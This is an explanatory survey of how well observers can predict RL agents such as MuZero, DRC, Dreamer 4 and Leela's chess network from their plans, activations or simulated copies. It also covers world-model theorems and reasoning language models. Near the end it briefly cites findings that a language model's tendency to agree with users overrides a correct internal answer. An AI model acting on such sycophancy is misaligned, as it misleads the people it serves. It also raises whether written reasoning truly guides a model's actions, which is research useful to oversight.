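With 50,000 training examples, access to the plan raised the accuracy of predicting MuZero's actions from 40% to 87%. If errors at different steps were independent, this would correspond to predicting each action correctly 97% of the time instead of 83%. Chung and colleagues give numbers only for this comparison and chart the others. The table summarises how they describe the gains.

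| Agent | Inner state | Gain for the next five actions | Gain for the blue tile |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuZero | most visited rollout | large | large |
| Thinker | all rollouts and the tree representation | large, similar to MuZero's | large |
| DRC | hidden states at every tick | moderate | none |
| IMPALA | last convolutional block | moderate (paper) or minimal (slides) | none |

The predictor got most of MuZero's sequences right because MuZero often continues with the same plan. In this experiment, it always took the most visited move at the root, then searched again from a position that its previous search had already examined. But the new search can produce a different plan, which can't be predicted from the old one. This probably accounts for some of the 13% of sequences that the predictor got wrong.

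Chung and colleagues describe IMPALA's result differently in their paper and their slides. In the paper, they write that DRC and IMPALA both improve moderately. In the slides, they call IMPALA's gain minimal and say that the order of the gains matches how much each kind of agent plans. The paper's wording supports dividing the agents into two groups, while the slides' wording supports a three-way ranking. The more cautious reading is that the experiment clearly separates MuZero and Thinker from the other two, and that any difference between DRC and IMPALA is small.

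Chung and colleagues offer two explanations for the moderate gains. The activations might contain a plan, or they might only represent the board in a form that is easier to learn from than the picture. The experiment can't distinguish between these. IMPALA shows that an inner state can help without containing any new information, because the agent has no memory and computes its activations from the current board, which the predictor already has. With enough data, a predictor could therefore do just as well from the board alone. A sufficiently powerful predictor could also reproduce MuZero's plan by repeating the search, apart from any randomness in it. DRC is different because its memory lasts from one move to the next, so it may choose different moves on identical boards. Its hidden states could therefore contain useful information that the board doesn't, but they didn't help much more than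 IMPALA's activations.

Chung and colleagues suggest that DRC and IMPALA leave the blue tile out of their activations because it has no effect on the reward. A further test gives this some support: the predictor did slightly better on the tile when it received the output of all three of IMPALA's convolutional blocks, probably because the earlier blocks still register the tile's colour. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the predictor also receives a picture of the board, which shows the tile. It lacks the agent's route in a form that it can compare with the tile's position. The predictor compresses each set of activations into 128 numbers before combining it with the board, which may make it hard to look up what DRC's memory holds for a particular square.

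The world models in MuZero and Thinker were also trained in a way that helped with this task. An added training term penalised differences between the predicted picture and the real one, so that the model would reproduce features that don't affect the reward. The predictor could therefore use imagined boards that showed both the agent and the blue tile. Chung and colleagues, who added the term, present this as an advantage of explicit planners, since designers can train a world model to represent whatever an observer might want to know, including things that a badly designed reward ignores.

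### Running a copy of the agent

In the simulation-based approach, the observer trains a world model alongside the agent, runs a copy of the agent in it for five steps, and gives the resulting rollout to the predictor. A single rollout is enough because both the model and the agent's choices are deterministic. This approach doesn't look inside the agent. Chung and colleagues compare it to putting an animal in an artificial environment and watching what it does, and the other approach to recording the animal's neural activity.

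Chung and colleagues used this approach only for DRC and IMPALA. MuZero and Thinker already produce their own rollouts, and simulating these agents would be much harder. They would have to plan at every simulated step, so the model would need to stay accurate for ten steps instead of five. MuZero would also need a full search for each of the five simulated moves.

This approach predicted both the actions and the blue tile better for DRC and IMPALA than access to plans did for MuZero and Thinker. If the world model were perfect, the copy would do exactly what the real agent does, and the predictor could read the answer directly from the copy's behavior. Chung and colleagues' model came close, predicting boards accurately with only slight blurring, so the result mostly reflects the quality of the model.

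With a good world model, an observer could predict IMPALA's moves more easily than MuZero's, even though IMPALA is supposed to have no plan to read. An agent's category may therefore be a good guide to how much its internal computations reveal about its next actions, but it doesn't determine how predictable the agent is.

The approach is demanding because the world model has to produce whatever the agent takes as input. In Sokoban, this is a small picture of a grid. For a car, the model would have to predict camera images of real traffic, and Chung and colleagues give this as an example where the approach may be unsuitable.

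### What happens when the world model is poor

To find out how much the two approaches depend on a good model, Chung and colleagues made accurate prediction difficult in three ways. The table's last column describes what each model predicted in a sample level when the agent's next five actions were all "up".

| Setting | What changed | Errors in the predicted boards |
|---|---|---|
| Small model | the recurrent part of the model had 32 channels instead of 128 | the agent pushed a box through a wall, and the blue tile was missing |
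| Random no-ops | a quarter of the agent's actions had no effect | the agent gradually faded from the picture |
| Misplaced agent | the picture showed the agent at a random position within one step of its real one | the agent disappeared completely |

The fading comes from using a deterministic model in a random environment. The model can't represent a 75% chance that the agent is on one square and a 25% chance that it is on another, so it draws a mixture of both.

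Action prediction accuracy generally fell less when observers used MuZero's and Thinker's plans than when they simulated DRC and IMPALA. Chung and colleagues explain that a plan can help predict an agent's actions even when it is wrong about the world. If MuZero's model wrongly predicts that a box will go through a wall, MuZero may try the push, and an observer who reads the plan will correctly expect the attempt. But a simulated copy of DRC receives the faulty board as its input. If that board is unlike any it saw in training, the copy may behave very differently from the real agent. MuZero and Thinker had also learned to act with their imperfect models throughout training, whereas DRC and IMPALA had never encountered theirs.

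This explanation is plausible, but the comparison has several weaknesses. Simulation started from a higher accuracy, so a larger drop doesn't prove that it ended up worse. Chung and colleagues also tested the two approaches on different agents. They could have compared both on one agent by reading DRC's hidden states in the same three settings, but they compared only plans and simulations. To limit computation, they also trained only one agent per algorithm for each setting, instead of three.

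In the setting with random no-ops, part of the drop comes from the no-ops themselves rather than the world model. To predict the agent's next five actions, the observer has to know whether the current action and the four after it take effect. The probability that all five do is $0.75^5$, or about 24%. If the agent repeats every move that fails, and no two consecutive moves in its plan are the same, even the best forecast is right only about 24% of the time. A walk along a straight corridor is easier to predict, because repeating a move doesn't change the sequence. The misplaced agent is also hard to interpret, because all four agents played badly when they couldn't be sure where they were.

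For the blue tile, neither approach was consistently more robust. Chung and colleagues suspect that a poor model often gets the event itself wrong, as when the small model left out the tile. Knowing the agent's moves then helps little.

### From four agents to three categories

The experiment included two explicit planners, MuZero and Thinker, but only one implicit planner, DRC, and one non-planner, IMPALA. Using nine predictors per algorithm makes the results for these agents more reliable, but the results don't show how other implicit planners or non-planners would have done. Chung and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only four algorithms and a limited set of environments. The environment was always Sokoban, apart from the changes described above.

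The comparison between categories is also confounded by the kind of information the predictor received. The predictor got a sequence of moves from MuZero and Thinker, but unlabelled activations from DRC and IMPALA. When simulation supplied sequences of moves for DRC and IMPALA as well, their disadvantage disappeared. This suggests that prediction depends on having a rollout, whatever its source. Testing whether explicit planners are more transparent in other respects would require giving the predictor MuZero's or Thinker's network activations without the rollouts.

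Each agent also generated its own test data, so differences in playing style could affect the results. The IMPALA agent, for example, can get stuck walking back and forth, which makes its next five actions easy to predict from the board. Comparing each agent with its own baseline, as Chung and colleagues do, reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because an agent's inner state can't improve predictions much where the baseline is already accurate.

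The version of MuZero tested has a world model that predicts visible boards, unlike the original's. The moves in the original's most visited rollout would be just as easy to read, but the imagined boards wouldn't be, so the gain for the blue tile might well vanish. Chung and colleagues didn't test the moves by themselves, so it is unknown how much of the 87% depends on the boards.

DRC may have been at a disadvantage for two reasons. First, it was trained on only 25 million transitions. Other DRC networks seem to have been forming plans by that point, but probably poorer ones than they formed later. Second, the action task requires predicting moves in order, whereas the plans that linear probes decoded from a DRC network in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* are maps of routes, which give a direction for each square but no order of moves. Turning such a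 map into the next five moves takes several steps of reasoning, which Chung and colleagues' predictor would have had to learn from at most 50,000 examples. The network could therefore contain a detailed plan and still show only a moderate gain on this task.

Other questions might suit such a network better. Taufeeque and colleagues trained probes to predict which box their DRC would push next and which target it would fill next. The F1 scores were 74% and 54%, compared with 86% for the directions in which boxes would move. These scores exclude the first five steps of each episode, when the plan is still forming. Later in episodes, when the agent was about to start walking in circles, the score for box directions was only 51%, compared with 68% at matched moments when it wasn't. DRC's hidden states seem least informative when the agent has yet to settle on a plan, which is also when a warning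 about an irreversible mistake would be most useful.

### Later work on other agents

*Predictive Allostatic Organization in Recurrent and Spiking Agents Under Partial Observability* (2026) studies simulated agents outside Sokoban that have to manage their energy and avoid threats while seeing only part of their surroundings. Their early internal activity predicted better than chance whether they would later succeed, but it was less informative about particular events, such as the next contact or the next hit from a threat. The paper interprets this to mean that the agents represent broad situations, such as an urgent need for energy, rather than exactly when something will happen. If this also applies to DRC and IMPALA, predicting five exact moves is a poor measure of how much their activations reveal. A better test would still have to ask about something that matters to the agent, since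 the blue tile was a simple yes-or-no event and the activations didn't help predict it.

*Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents* (2026) compares simulated agents with real fruit flies walking on a ball. It uses activity before a turn to predict the turn's direction, then fits the same decoder to the walk's speed and rotation over the same period. For the flies, behaviour alone predicted the direction 60.5% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. As in Chung and colleagues' experiment, the baseline is what an observer could have predicted without looking inside. It also keeps researchers from overrating a decoder that succeeds only because the agent always turns the same way, which they could predict without its activations.

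*Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (2026) applies the same approach to language models that reason in text before they answer. It takes activations from a middle layer at the end of each sentence and trains a linear probe on them to predict how likely the model is to show a certain behaviour later. The probe was much more accurate than random guesses or always predicting the average. Neither baseline uses the text the model has written so far, so the comparison doesn't show how much the activations add to what a careful reader could have predicted from that text.

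Predictors that rely on behaviour alone also face a theoretical limit. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) constructs an example in which two different internal world models are equally consistent with everything an observer has recorded. If an intervention changes the environment, an AI with one model would make the opposite decision from an AI with the other. More records of the same kind wouldn't help the observer tell which model an AI has.

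Chung and colleagues' baseline predictor is vulnerable to this problem because it learns only from boards and actions. Simulation avoids part of the problem by running the agent itself, but it needs a world model that is accurate in the new environment. Reading the agent's inner state may help if that state keeps its meaning. Rollouts are more likely to do so than activations, because a rollout is still a list of intended moves on an unfamiliar board, while the predictor has to learn from examples how to interpret activations. Chung and colleagues tested their predictors on new levels of the same kind, so their results don't show how either approach would handle a larger change.

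## Agents that the rule does not sort cleanly

Chung and colleagues classify an agent by the algorithm that trains it, but the two questions used to apply their rule are about how the trained agent chooses its actions. MuZero, Thinker, DRC and IMPALA get the same category either way, but the category can differ for an agent that uses a model only during training, or for a network that learned from a search program and plays without one. Model-free agents cause a different problem, because some may contain a world model that nobody designed.

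### Dyna: simulated moves between real ones

Sutton's Dyna adds background planning to Q-learning. After each real move, the agent updates its values and records the result in its model. In a deterministic game, the model can be a table of the next state and reward for every move the agent has tried. Before its next real move, the agent picks a fixed number of recorded moves at random and applies the Q-learning update to each.

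Suppose the agent solves the small Sokoban level in six moves on its first attempt, and its step size is 1. After these real moves, only the final push has gained value. To pass that value back to the first move, the agent has to draw the fifth move from its records, later the fourth, and so on. With six recorded moves, it takes six draws on average to get each of the five moves it needs, so about 30 simulated updates are enough. An agent that had also recorded many useless moves would need more.

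After training, a Dyna agent chooses a move by comparing four values stored in a table, without using its model. If the training algorithm decides the category, Dyna is an explicit planner, because it plans with a model. By the two questions, the finished agent is a non-planner, at least if planning is identified by a benefit from extra thinking time, because the stored values stay the same however long the agent waits. But under a strict reading of the definitions, it can't be a non-planner either, because a non-planner must have no learned world model.

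An agent's classification can also change when it stops learning. While it is learning, a simulated update between two real moves may change the value of the next action, in which case planning has informed that choice.

### Dreamer: a policy trained on imagined play

Dreamer, a family of agents by Danijar Hafner and colleagues, applies the same idea with neural networks. Its world model learns from recorded play to encode observations as a compact latent state and to predict how this state changes after each action. The policy acts inside the model, starting from recorded situations, and an actor-critic algorithm improves it using the predicted rewards. *World Models* (2026), a survey, describes this as moving the computation for planning into training, so that the trained policy can act quickly without a search.

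The critic learns from targets that combine predicted rewards with its own estimates. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives the formula as

$$V_t^{\lambda} = \hat r_t + \gamma\big((1-\lambda)\,V(z_{t+1}) + \lambda\,V_{t+1}^{\lambda}\big)$$

where $z_{t+1}$ is the next imagined state, $\hat r_t$ the predicted reward and $V$ the critic's estimate. The number $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how far the target relies on the rest of the imagined rollout instead of on the critic's estimate of the next state.

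Suppose the policy imagines the last three moves of the Sokoban solution (left, up, right), with $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\lambda = 0.95$. The final push has a target of 1. If the critic values the position before that push at 0.8, the target for "up" is $0.9 \times (0.05 \times 0.8 + 0.95 \times 1)$, or 0.89. If it values the position before "up" at 0.6, the target for "left" is 0.79. With $\lambda = 0$, the target for "left" would be only 0.54.

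*A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* warns that errors in the model can bias the policy. The problem can grow as the policy improves, because a changed policy visits situations the recorded data don't cover. One remedy is to add the updated policy's rollouts to the model's training data, as *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) describes for a robot-control system.

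### Dreamer 4 in Minecraft

The same survey's example from the Dreamer family is Dreamer 4, which Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, trained to play Minecraft without ever letting it touch the game during training. It learned from 2,541 hours of recorded human play in three phases:

1. A transformer with 1.6 billion parameters learned to predict the next video frame, in compressed form, from earlier frames and actions.
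2. The transformer received an extra input naming the current task, and small output networks learned to predict the human player's actions and the rewards. This gave the agent a first policy by imitation.
3. The transformer stayed frozen while the policy improved on imagined play. Training made actions more likely if they led to a better result than the critic expected and less likely otherwise, with a penalty for moving far from the imitation policy.

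The third phase ignores how much better or worse the result was, so that tasks with large returns don't dominate.

Hafner and colleagues then tested Dreamer 4 in the real game, in 1,000 episodes of 60 minutes, each starting in a random world with no items. It made a stone pickaxe in more than 90% of episodes, made an iron pickaxe in 29% and found diamonds in 0.7%. An agent built on Gemma 3, a general vision-language model, made an iron pickaxe in 11%. Dreamer 4 was the first agent to find diamonds after learning only from recordings; earlier agents that found them had practised in the game. People with Minecraft experience need about 20 minutes, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions, to find diamonds.

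A person playing inside the model completed 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat, compared with 5 in the best earlier Minecraft model. But the newer model had a memory of only 9.6 seconds, and items in the player's inventory sometimes changed without reason.

Dreamer 4 does not simulate any futures when it plays the real game, so it seems to fall outside the explicit planners. However, its policy is a small output network on top of the world model's transformer, so every action depends on the model's internal representation of the game. An imitation policy built on this representation did better than one built on Gemma 3 or one trained from scratch. Whether Dreamer 4 "uses a world model to choose its actions" therefore depends on what counts as use. In the definitions of planning, it means predicting what would follow from different actions, which Dreamer 4 does not do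 when it plays.

The second question is harder to answer. Finding a diamond takes a long series of steps in the right order, but during the test the agent got each task from a fixed list. The order of the steps is therefore not evidence that the agent planned.

Such an agent has no plan that an observer could read to predict its behaviour, but the observer could run a copy of the policy in the agent's world model. In Chung and colleagues' experiments, this approach predicted DRC and IMPALA best, as long as the model was accurate.

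Knowing that an agent uses a model is not enough to classify it. *Normalizing Flows are Capable World Models* (2026) uses the same modelling method to plan moves in Flappy Bird and to train a policy on imagined play in Atari Boxing. The Flappy Bird agent is an explicit planner, but the Boxing agent is hard to classify for the same reason as Dreamer.

### An early comparison of the two uses

*Understanding Decision-Time vs. Background Planning in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Alver and Precup, 2022), a version of the study described earlier, tested whether a model works better for decision-time or background planning. In a small gridworld, it gave both kinds of planner ten models of varying quality. In the worst models, policies that looked better did worse in reality, while the best models ranked policies correctly.

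Decision-time planning did better than background planning with the misleading models and worse with the good ones. The decision-time planner was very simple. It tried out a fixed policy in the model and improved on it by one step. The background planner moved further from its starting policy, which helps if the model is right and hurts if it is wrong. With more search, the gap between the two planners shrank and eventually closed.

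The result was different for neural networks in slightly larger gridworlds. The more a background planner learned from simulated experience, the more slowly it approached the best possible performance, and with simulated experience alone it sometimes never reached it. Decision-time planning performed only slightly worse when its simulations grew from one step to 15. It also did better than background planning in new test environments, because it could still plan there, while the background planner could only apply the policy it already had.

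Dreamer 4's policy improves in the third phase of training on simulated experience alone, the condition that did worst in the gridworlds, so that weakness is not fundamental. Dreamer 4 has advantages that the gridworld agents lacked, including a far larger model and a starting policy trained to imitate people. Hafner and colleagues didn't compare it with an agent that plans during play, so it remains unknown whether a model at that scale is better used for planning or for generating training experience.

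### A chess network without its search

A network can also learn from search and then play without it. Hamrick and colleagues did this with MuZero by switching off its search after training. Leela Chess Zero, the strongest neural chess engine, uses Monte Carlo Tree Search with the known rules of chess, and its policy network learns to match the visit counts from these searches. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the policy network alone. The network processes each position once and outputs a probability for each legal move, yet it reaches a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

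Leela's network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters, and it keeps a separate list of activations for each of the 64 squares. Jenner and colleagues began with 900,000 chess puzzles, each with a single winning move. They removed the puzzles that a weaker network could solve, because simple patterns might be enough to solve these. They also removed the puzzles that Leela failed, which left about 22,500.

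In one of these puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, Black's pawn must capture it, and White checkmates with a rook on h4. If the network looks ahead, information about the rook's later move to h4 should affect its choice of the knight move. Jenner and colleagues tested this in three ways.

The first was activation patching. They changed a small detail of the position, such as adding or removing a piece, so that a different move became best. Then they ran the network on the original position but replaced the activations of a single square, in a single layer, with those from the changed position. If the network's choice shifted, it had depended on information stored at that square. In the tenth layer, patching the square of the player's next move, such as h4, lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most influential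 of the 61 squares with no special role lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

Jenner and colleagues also found that one attention head, a component that passes information between squares, often carried information from the square of the later move back to that of the first. Deleting this one connection lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Another 78 of the network's 360 heads connect squares that a knight, bishop or rook could move between. When they blocked the heads for the relevant piece from carrying information out of the later square, the log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles. The network seems to compute what the piece would do after it arrived.

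A simple probe predicted the player's next move after the opponent's reply with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on a network with random weights.

These tests cover positions selected to require foresight, and they follow only the winning line, so they don't show that the network compares that line with other lines. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports evidence that the network considers several sequences of moves, and that it processes information about positions up to seven moves ahead, counting both players' moves. How far it looks ahead varies greatly between positions.

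### Solutions that the network finds and then rejects

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found that this look-ahead does not fully explain which move Leela chooses. They applied Leela's output layer to its activations after each of the 15 layers to see which move the network would have chosen at that point. In many puzzles, the winning move ranked first at an intermediate layer, but the final output was a different move. Almost half of these puzzles end in checkmate.

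They repeated the look-ahead tests on 8,648 such puzzles. The effects were similar to those for puzzles the network solves, but somewhat smaller. Probes could still read the later move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. In one example, cutting the single attention connection lowered the probability of the winning move from 5.8% to 1.0%. The look-ahead was therefore working and favoured the right move, but something else outweighed it.

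Sandmann and colleagues attribute this to a learned preference for safe play. The winning move involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of the puzzles, and in 68.3% the network played a quiet move instead. When they shifted the network's activations to give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change raised the share solved from 88.6% to 92.4%. The network solved 519 puzzles it had previously failed and failed 129 it had previously solved.

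Sandmann and colleagues tested these positions with the search used in training, and it gave the winning move 93.1% of its visits on average. The training objective therefore did not cause the network to reject these moves. With enough search, the complete engine can find moves that its network rejects.

In these puzzles, an observer who could read the winning line from Leela's activations would predict the wrong move, which weakens the link between having a plan and being predictable.

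### One set of weights, two categories

Leela's network is an explicit planner when the search program runs it and, on this evidence, an implicit planner when it plays alone, even though its weights are the same in both cases. Its training also makes it hard to classify, because the version that Jenner and colleagues studied learned to imitate the choices of searches guided by an earlier network and never learned from its own play.

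The rule classifies reinforcement learning algorithms, so it does not cover the chess transformer from *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (Anian Ruoss and colleagues, 2024), which was trained without reinforcement learning. The transformer learned from position evaluations by Stockfish, a conventional chess program that searches, and it plays without any external search. Jenner and colleagues describe it as similar to Leela's network in architecture and strength, and suggest that it may have learned to look ahead too.

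| Agent | Source of planning in training | Planning with a model during play | By training | By how it plays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dyna, after learning | its own model | none | explicit planner | non-planner by the thinking-time test |
| Dreamer 4 | its own world model | none | explicit planner | not an explicit planner; no test of planning-like behaviour |
| Leela, complete engine | tree search | tree search | explicit planner | explicit planner |
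| Leela, network alone | tree search | none | explicit planner | implicit planner |
| Ruoss and colleagues' transformer | Stockfish | none | outside the rule | possibly an implicit planner |

The last column is more useful for predicting behaviour, because an observer can read only the computations that happen during play. For this purpose, the category should describe an agent as people use it, including any search program that runs with it.

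### A theorem about general agents

Model-free agents create a problem even if their training and use are the same. Both DRC's category and IMPALA's require an agent without a world model, but Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that any agent able to pursue a wide enough range of goals has learned one. Their theorem rests on four assumptions:

- The environment has finitely many states, at least two actions and transition probabilities that don't change over time. The agent can get from any state to any other.
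- The agent sees the complete state, and its policy is deterministic.
- The agent accepts goals as input. A goal can be a sequence of sub-goals or a choice between sequences, and its depth is the number of sub-goals in the longest one.
- For every goal of depth $n$ or less, the agent succeeds at least $1-\delta$ times as often as the best possible policy.

Let $P$ be the true probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. Then the agent's policy determines an estimate $\hat P$ that satisfies

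$$\big|\hat P - P\big| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

If $P = 0.75$, $n = 101$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the estimate is off by at most 0.065. For the same $P$, even an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best policy ($\delta = 0.9$) gives an estimate within 0.061 if it can handle goals of depth 1,001. For a rare event with $P = 0.01$, again with $n = 101$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the possible error is 0.015, which is larger than the probability itself, so the agent may have learned nothing about the event.

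Sokoban violates the first assumption, because a box pushed into a corner is stuck there. DRC also receives no goals as input. The theorem therefore does not show that DRC contains a world model, and evidence for one still has to come from its activations and weights.

### Reading transition probabilities from choices

In the proof, the agent chooses between two goals, and its first action reveals its choice. Cifuentes (2026) describes the goals in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*. For example, a robot's "forward" action succeeds 75% of the time at a certain spot, and an observer doesn't know this number. The robot has to return to the spot and try the action ten times. It first takes action $a$ if it is aiming for at most $k$ successes, or action $b$ if it is aiming for more than $k$.

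The robot can't influence how many attempts succeed, so it does best by choosing the more likely outcome:

| $k$ | Chance of at most $k$ successes | Chance of more than $k$ | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 22% | 78% | more than 6 |
| 7 | 47% | 53% | more than 7 |
| 8 | 76% | 24% | at most 8 |

The best choice switches between 7 and 8, so the observer estimates the probability at about 7.5 out of 10, or 0.75. An imperfect agent may switch at the wrong point. With $\delta = 0.1$, it could choose "at most 7", because 47% is just over nine tenths of 53%, but not "at most 6". More attempts make the estimate more precise, so the error shrinks as the goals get deeper.

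Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumptions, but the recovered probabilities were still accurate on average. The errors fell as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. The procedure needs a separate series of choices for each combination of state, action and next state. Even this small environment has 2,000 combinations, so the procedure would be slow in a realistic one.

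Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent is only good at reaching goals in the next step, its policy contains no information about how large any transition probability is.

### Random choices and hidden states

Cifuentes removes two of the assumptions, extending the result to agents that choose at random and to environments that the agent sees only in part. For random policies in fully visible environments, his bound for $n$ attempts is

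$$\big|\hat P - P\big| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)L}{n}} + \frac{2L}{3n} + \frac{1}{n}, \qquad L = \log\frac{2(1-\delta)}{1-2\delta}$$

These goals have a depth of $2n+1$, since each attempt requires reaching the spot and then getting a particular result. With 100 attempts, $P = 0.75$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the error is at most 0.071, compared with 0.046 for a deterministic agent at the same depth.

The result also requires $\delta$ to be below one half. If the robot tosses a coin to decide which outcome to aim for, it succeeds half of the time, which is at least half as often as the best policy. So when $\delta$ is one half or more, an agent can meet the requirement without having learned the probability.

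Cifuentes also shows that the agent only has to handle goals that offer just two alternative sequences, and there are far fewer of these than there are goals up to a given depth.

### A model in the policy is not a plan

Richens and colleagues say that the theorem establishes only that the policy encodes a world model, not what the agent uses it for, so it does not show that the agent plans. An observer could recover the transition probabilities just as well from an enormous table that lists the right action for every goal and situation, although looking up an entry involves no comparison of possible futures. Dyna's finished table is similar on a small scale, since planning helped to fill it but the agent doesn't plan when it reads it.

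Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, offer a definition that excludes such tables because it concerns the inside of a network. Let $w$ be the true state of the world, $\alpha(w)$ what the network observes and $f_1$ the first part of its computation. The network contains a world model $\varphi$ if a simple function $g$ satisfies

$$\varphi(w) = g\big(f_1(\alpha(w))\big)$$

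For a robot vacuum cleaner, $w$ is the real living room and $\varphi(w)$ might be the robot's position on a floor plan. The definition requires that a simple function, such as a linear probe, can compute this position from the network's activations.

Li and colleagues add conditions to exclude trivial cases. A model counts as learned only if no equally simple function can extract the same information directly from the input. The study of DRC used raw-board probes and interventions to test whether DRC's plans were learned and causal in much the same sense.

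This definition covers only the current state of the world. Li and colleagues deliberately leave the effects of actions to later work, so a network could satisfy the definition by tracking its position without being able to predict where a move would lead. Richens and colleagues' theorem concerns the effects of actions, but not where or how the agent represents them. Evidence of planning has to show that the network predicts the effects of its actions, where and how it represents those predictions, and that it uses them to choose between actions.

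The classification depends heavily on what "world model" means. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) counts any learned representation that captures aspects of an environment and supports understanding, prediction or decisions. In this sense, DRC clearly has a world model and IMPALA probably does too. Under the theorem's narrower meaning, every sufficiently general agent has one, so only more limited agents could be implicit planners or non-planners. The repair suggested earlier, reading "no world model" as "no built-in world model", preserves both categories, provided that the first question also concerns only built-in models.

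An observer could still use the theorem to extract a model from an agent, and might then run a copy of the agent inside that model. This is consistent with *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, where two different internal models fit the same records. The theorem's observer can set the agent any goal, which is much more informative than watching it. The observer also recovers the true probabilities, which may differ from the agent's own beliefs.

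### Language models that reason in text

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Some developers train these models by reinforcement learning, as DeepSeek did with DeepSeek-R1 in 2025. In this kind of training, the model writes chains of reasoning for problems with checkable answers, and the algorithm makes the successful chains more likely. Sandmann and colleagues describe such a model as a policy that guides a search through possible chains of thought, and compare the training to how Leela's network learns from its search.

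Given the small Sokoban level, a reasoning model might write that pushing right would leave the box in a corner, so it should step down and push from below. The model has predicted the result of an action, rejected that action and proposed another. MuZero does the same with a dynamics function and a search procedure, but the reasoning model uses one network to write both the prediction and the choice. Zhu points out that text describes actions as well as their consequences, so learning to predict the next word can teach a model to choose actions and predict their consequences.

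Such a model is not an explicit planner under the two questions, because it has no separate world model to query. It counts as an implicit planner if it plays better when it writes more before moving. But its plan would be in ordinary language, which an observer could read more easily than MuZero's hidden states. The categories were meant to indicate how much an agent's inner state reveals, and they would be a poor guide to that here.

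The advantage disappears if the written plan doesn't determine the answer, much as Leela's look-ahead doesn't always determine its move. Sandmann and colleagues cite related findings in language models, where a correct answer can be read from the middle layers but a tendency to agree with the user overrides it later. They leave open whether the same happens to solutions in mathematical reasoning.

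The experiments on DRC suggest a direct test. Researchers could change one step of the written plan, such as replacing "down" with "left", and let the model continue. If its moves follow the edited text, the text works as a plan. The model might instead notice the error and correct it, which would suggest that it evaluates what it writes. If it makes its original moves without correcting the text, the text probably does not guide them, and researchers would have to look for the plan in the activations.
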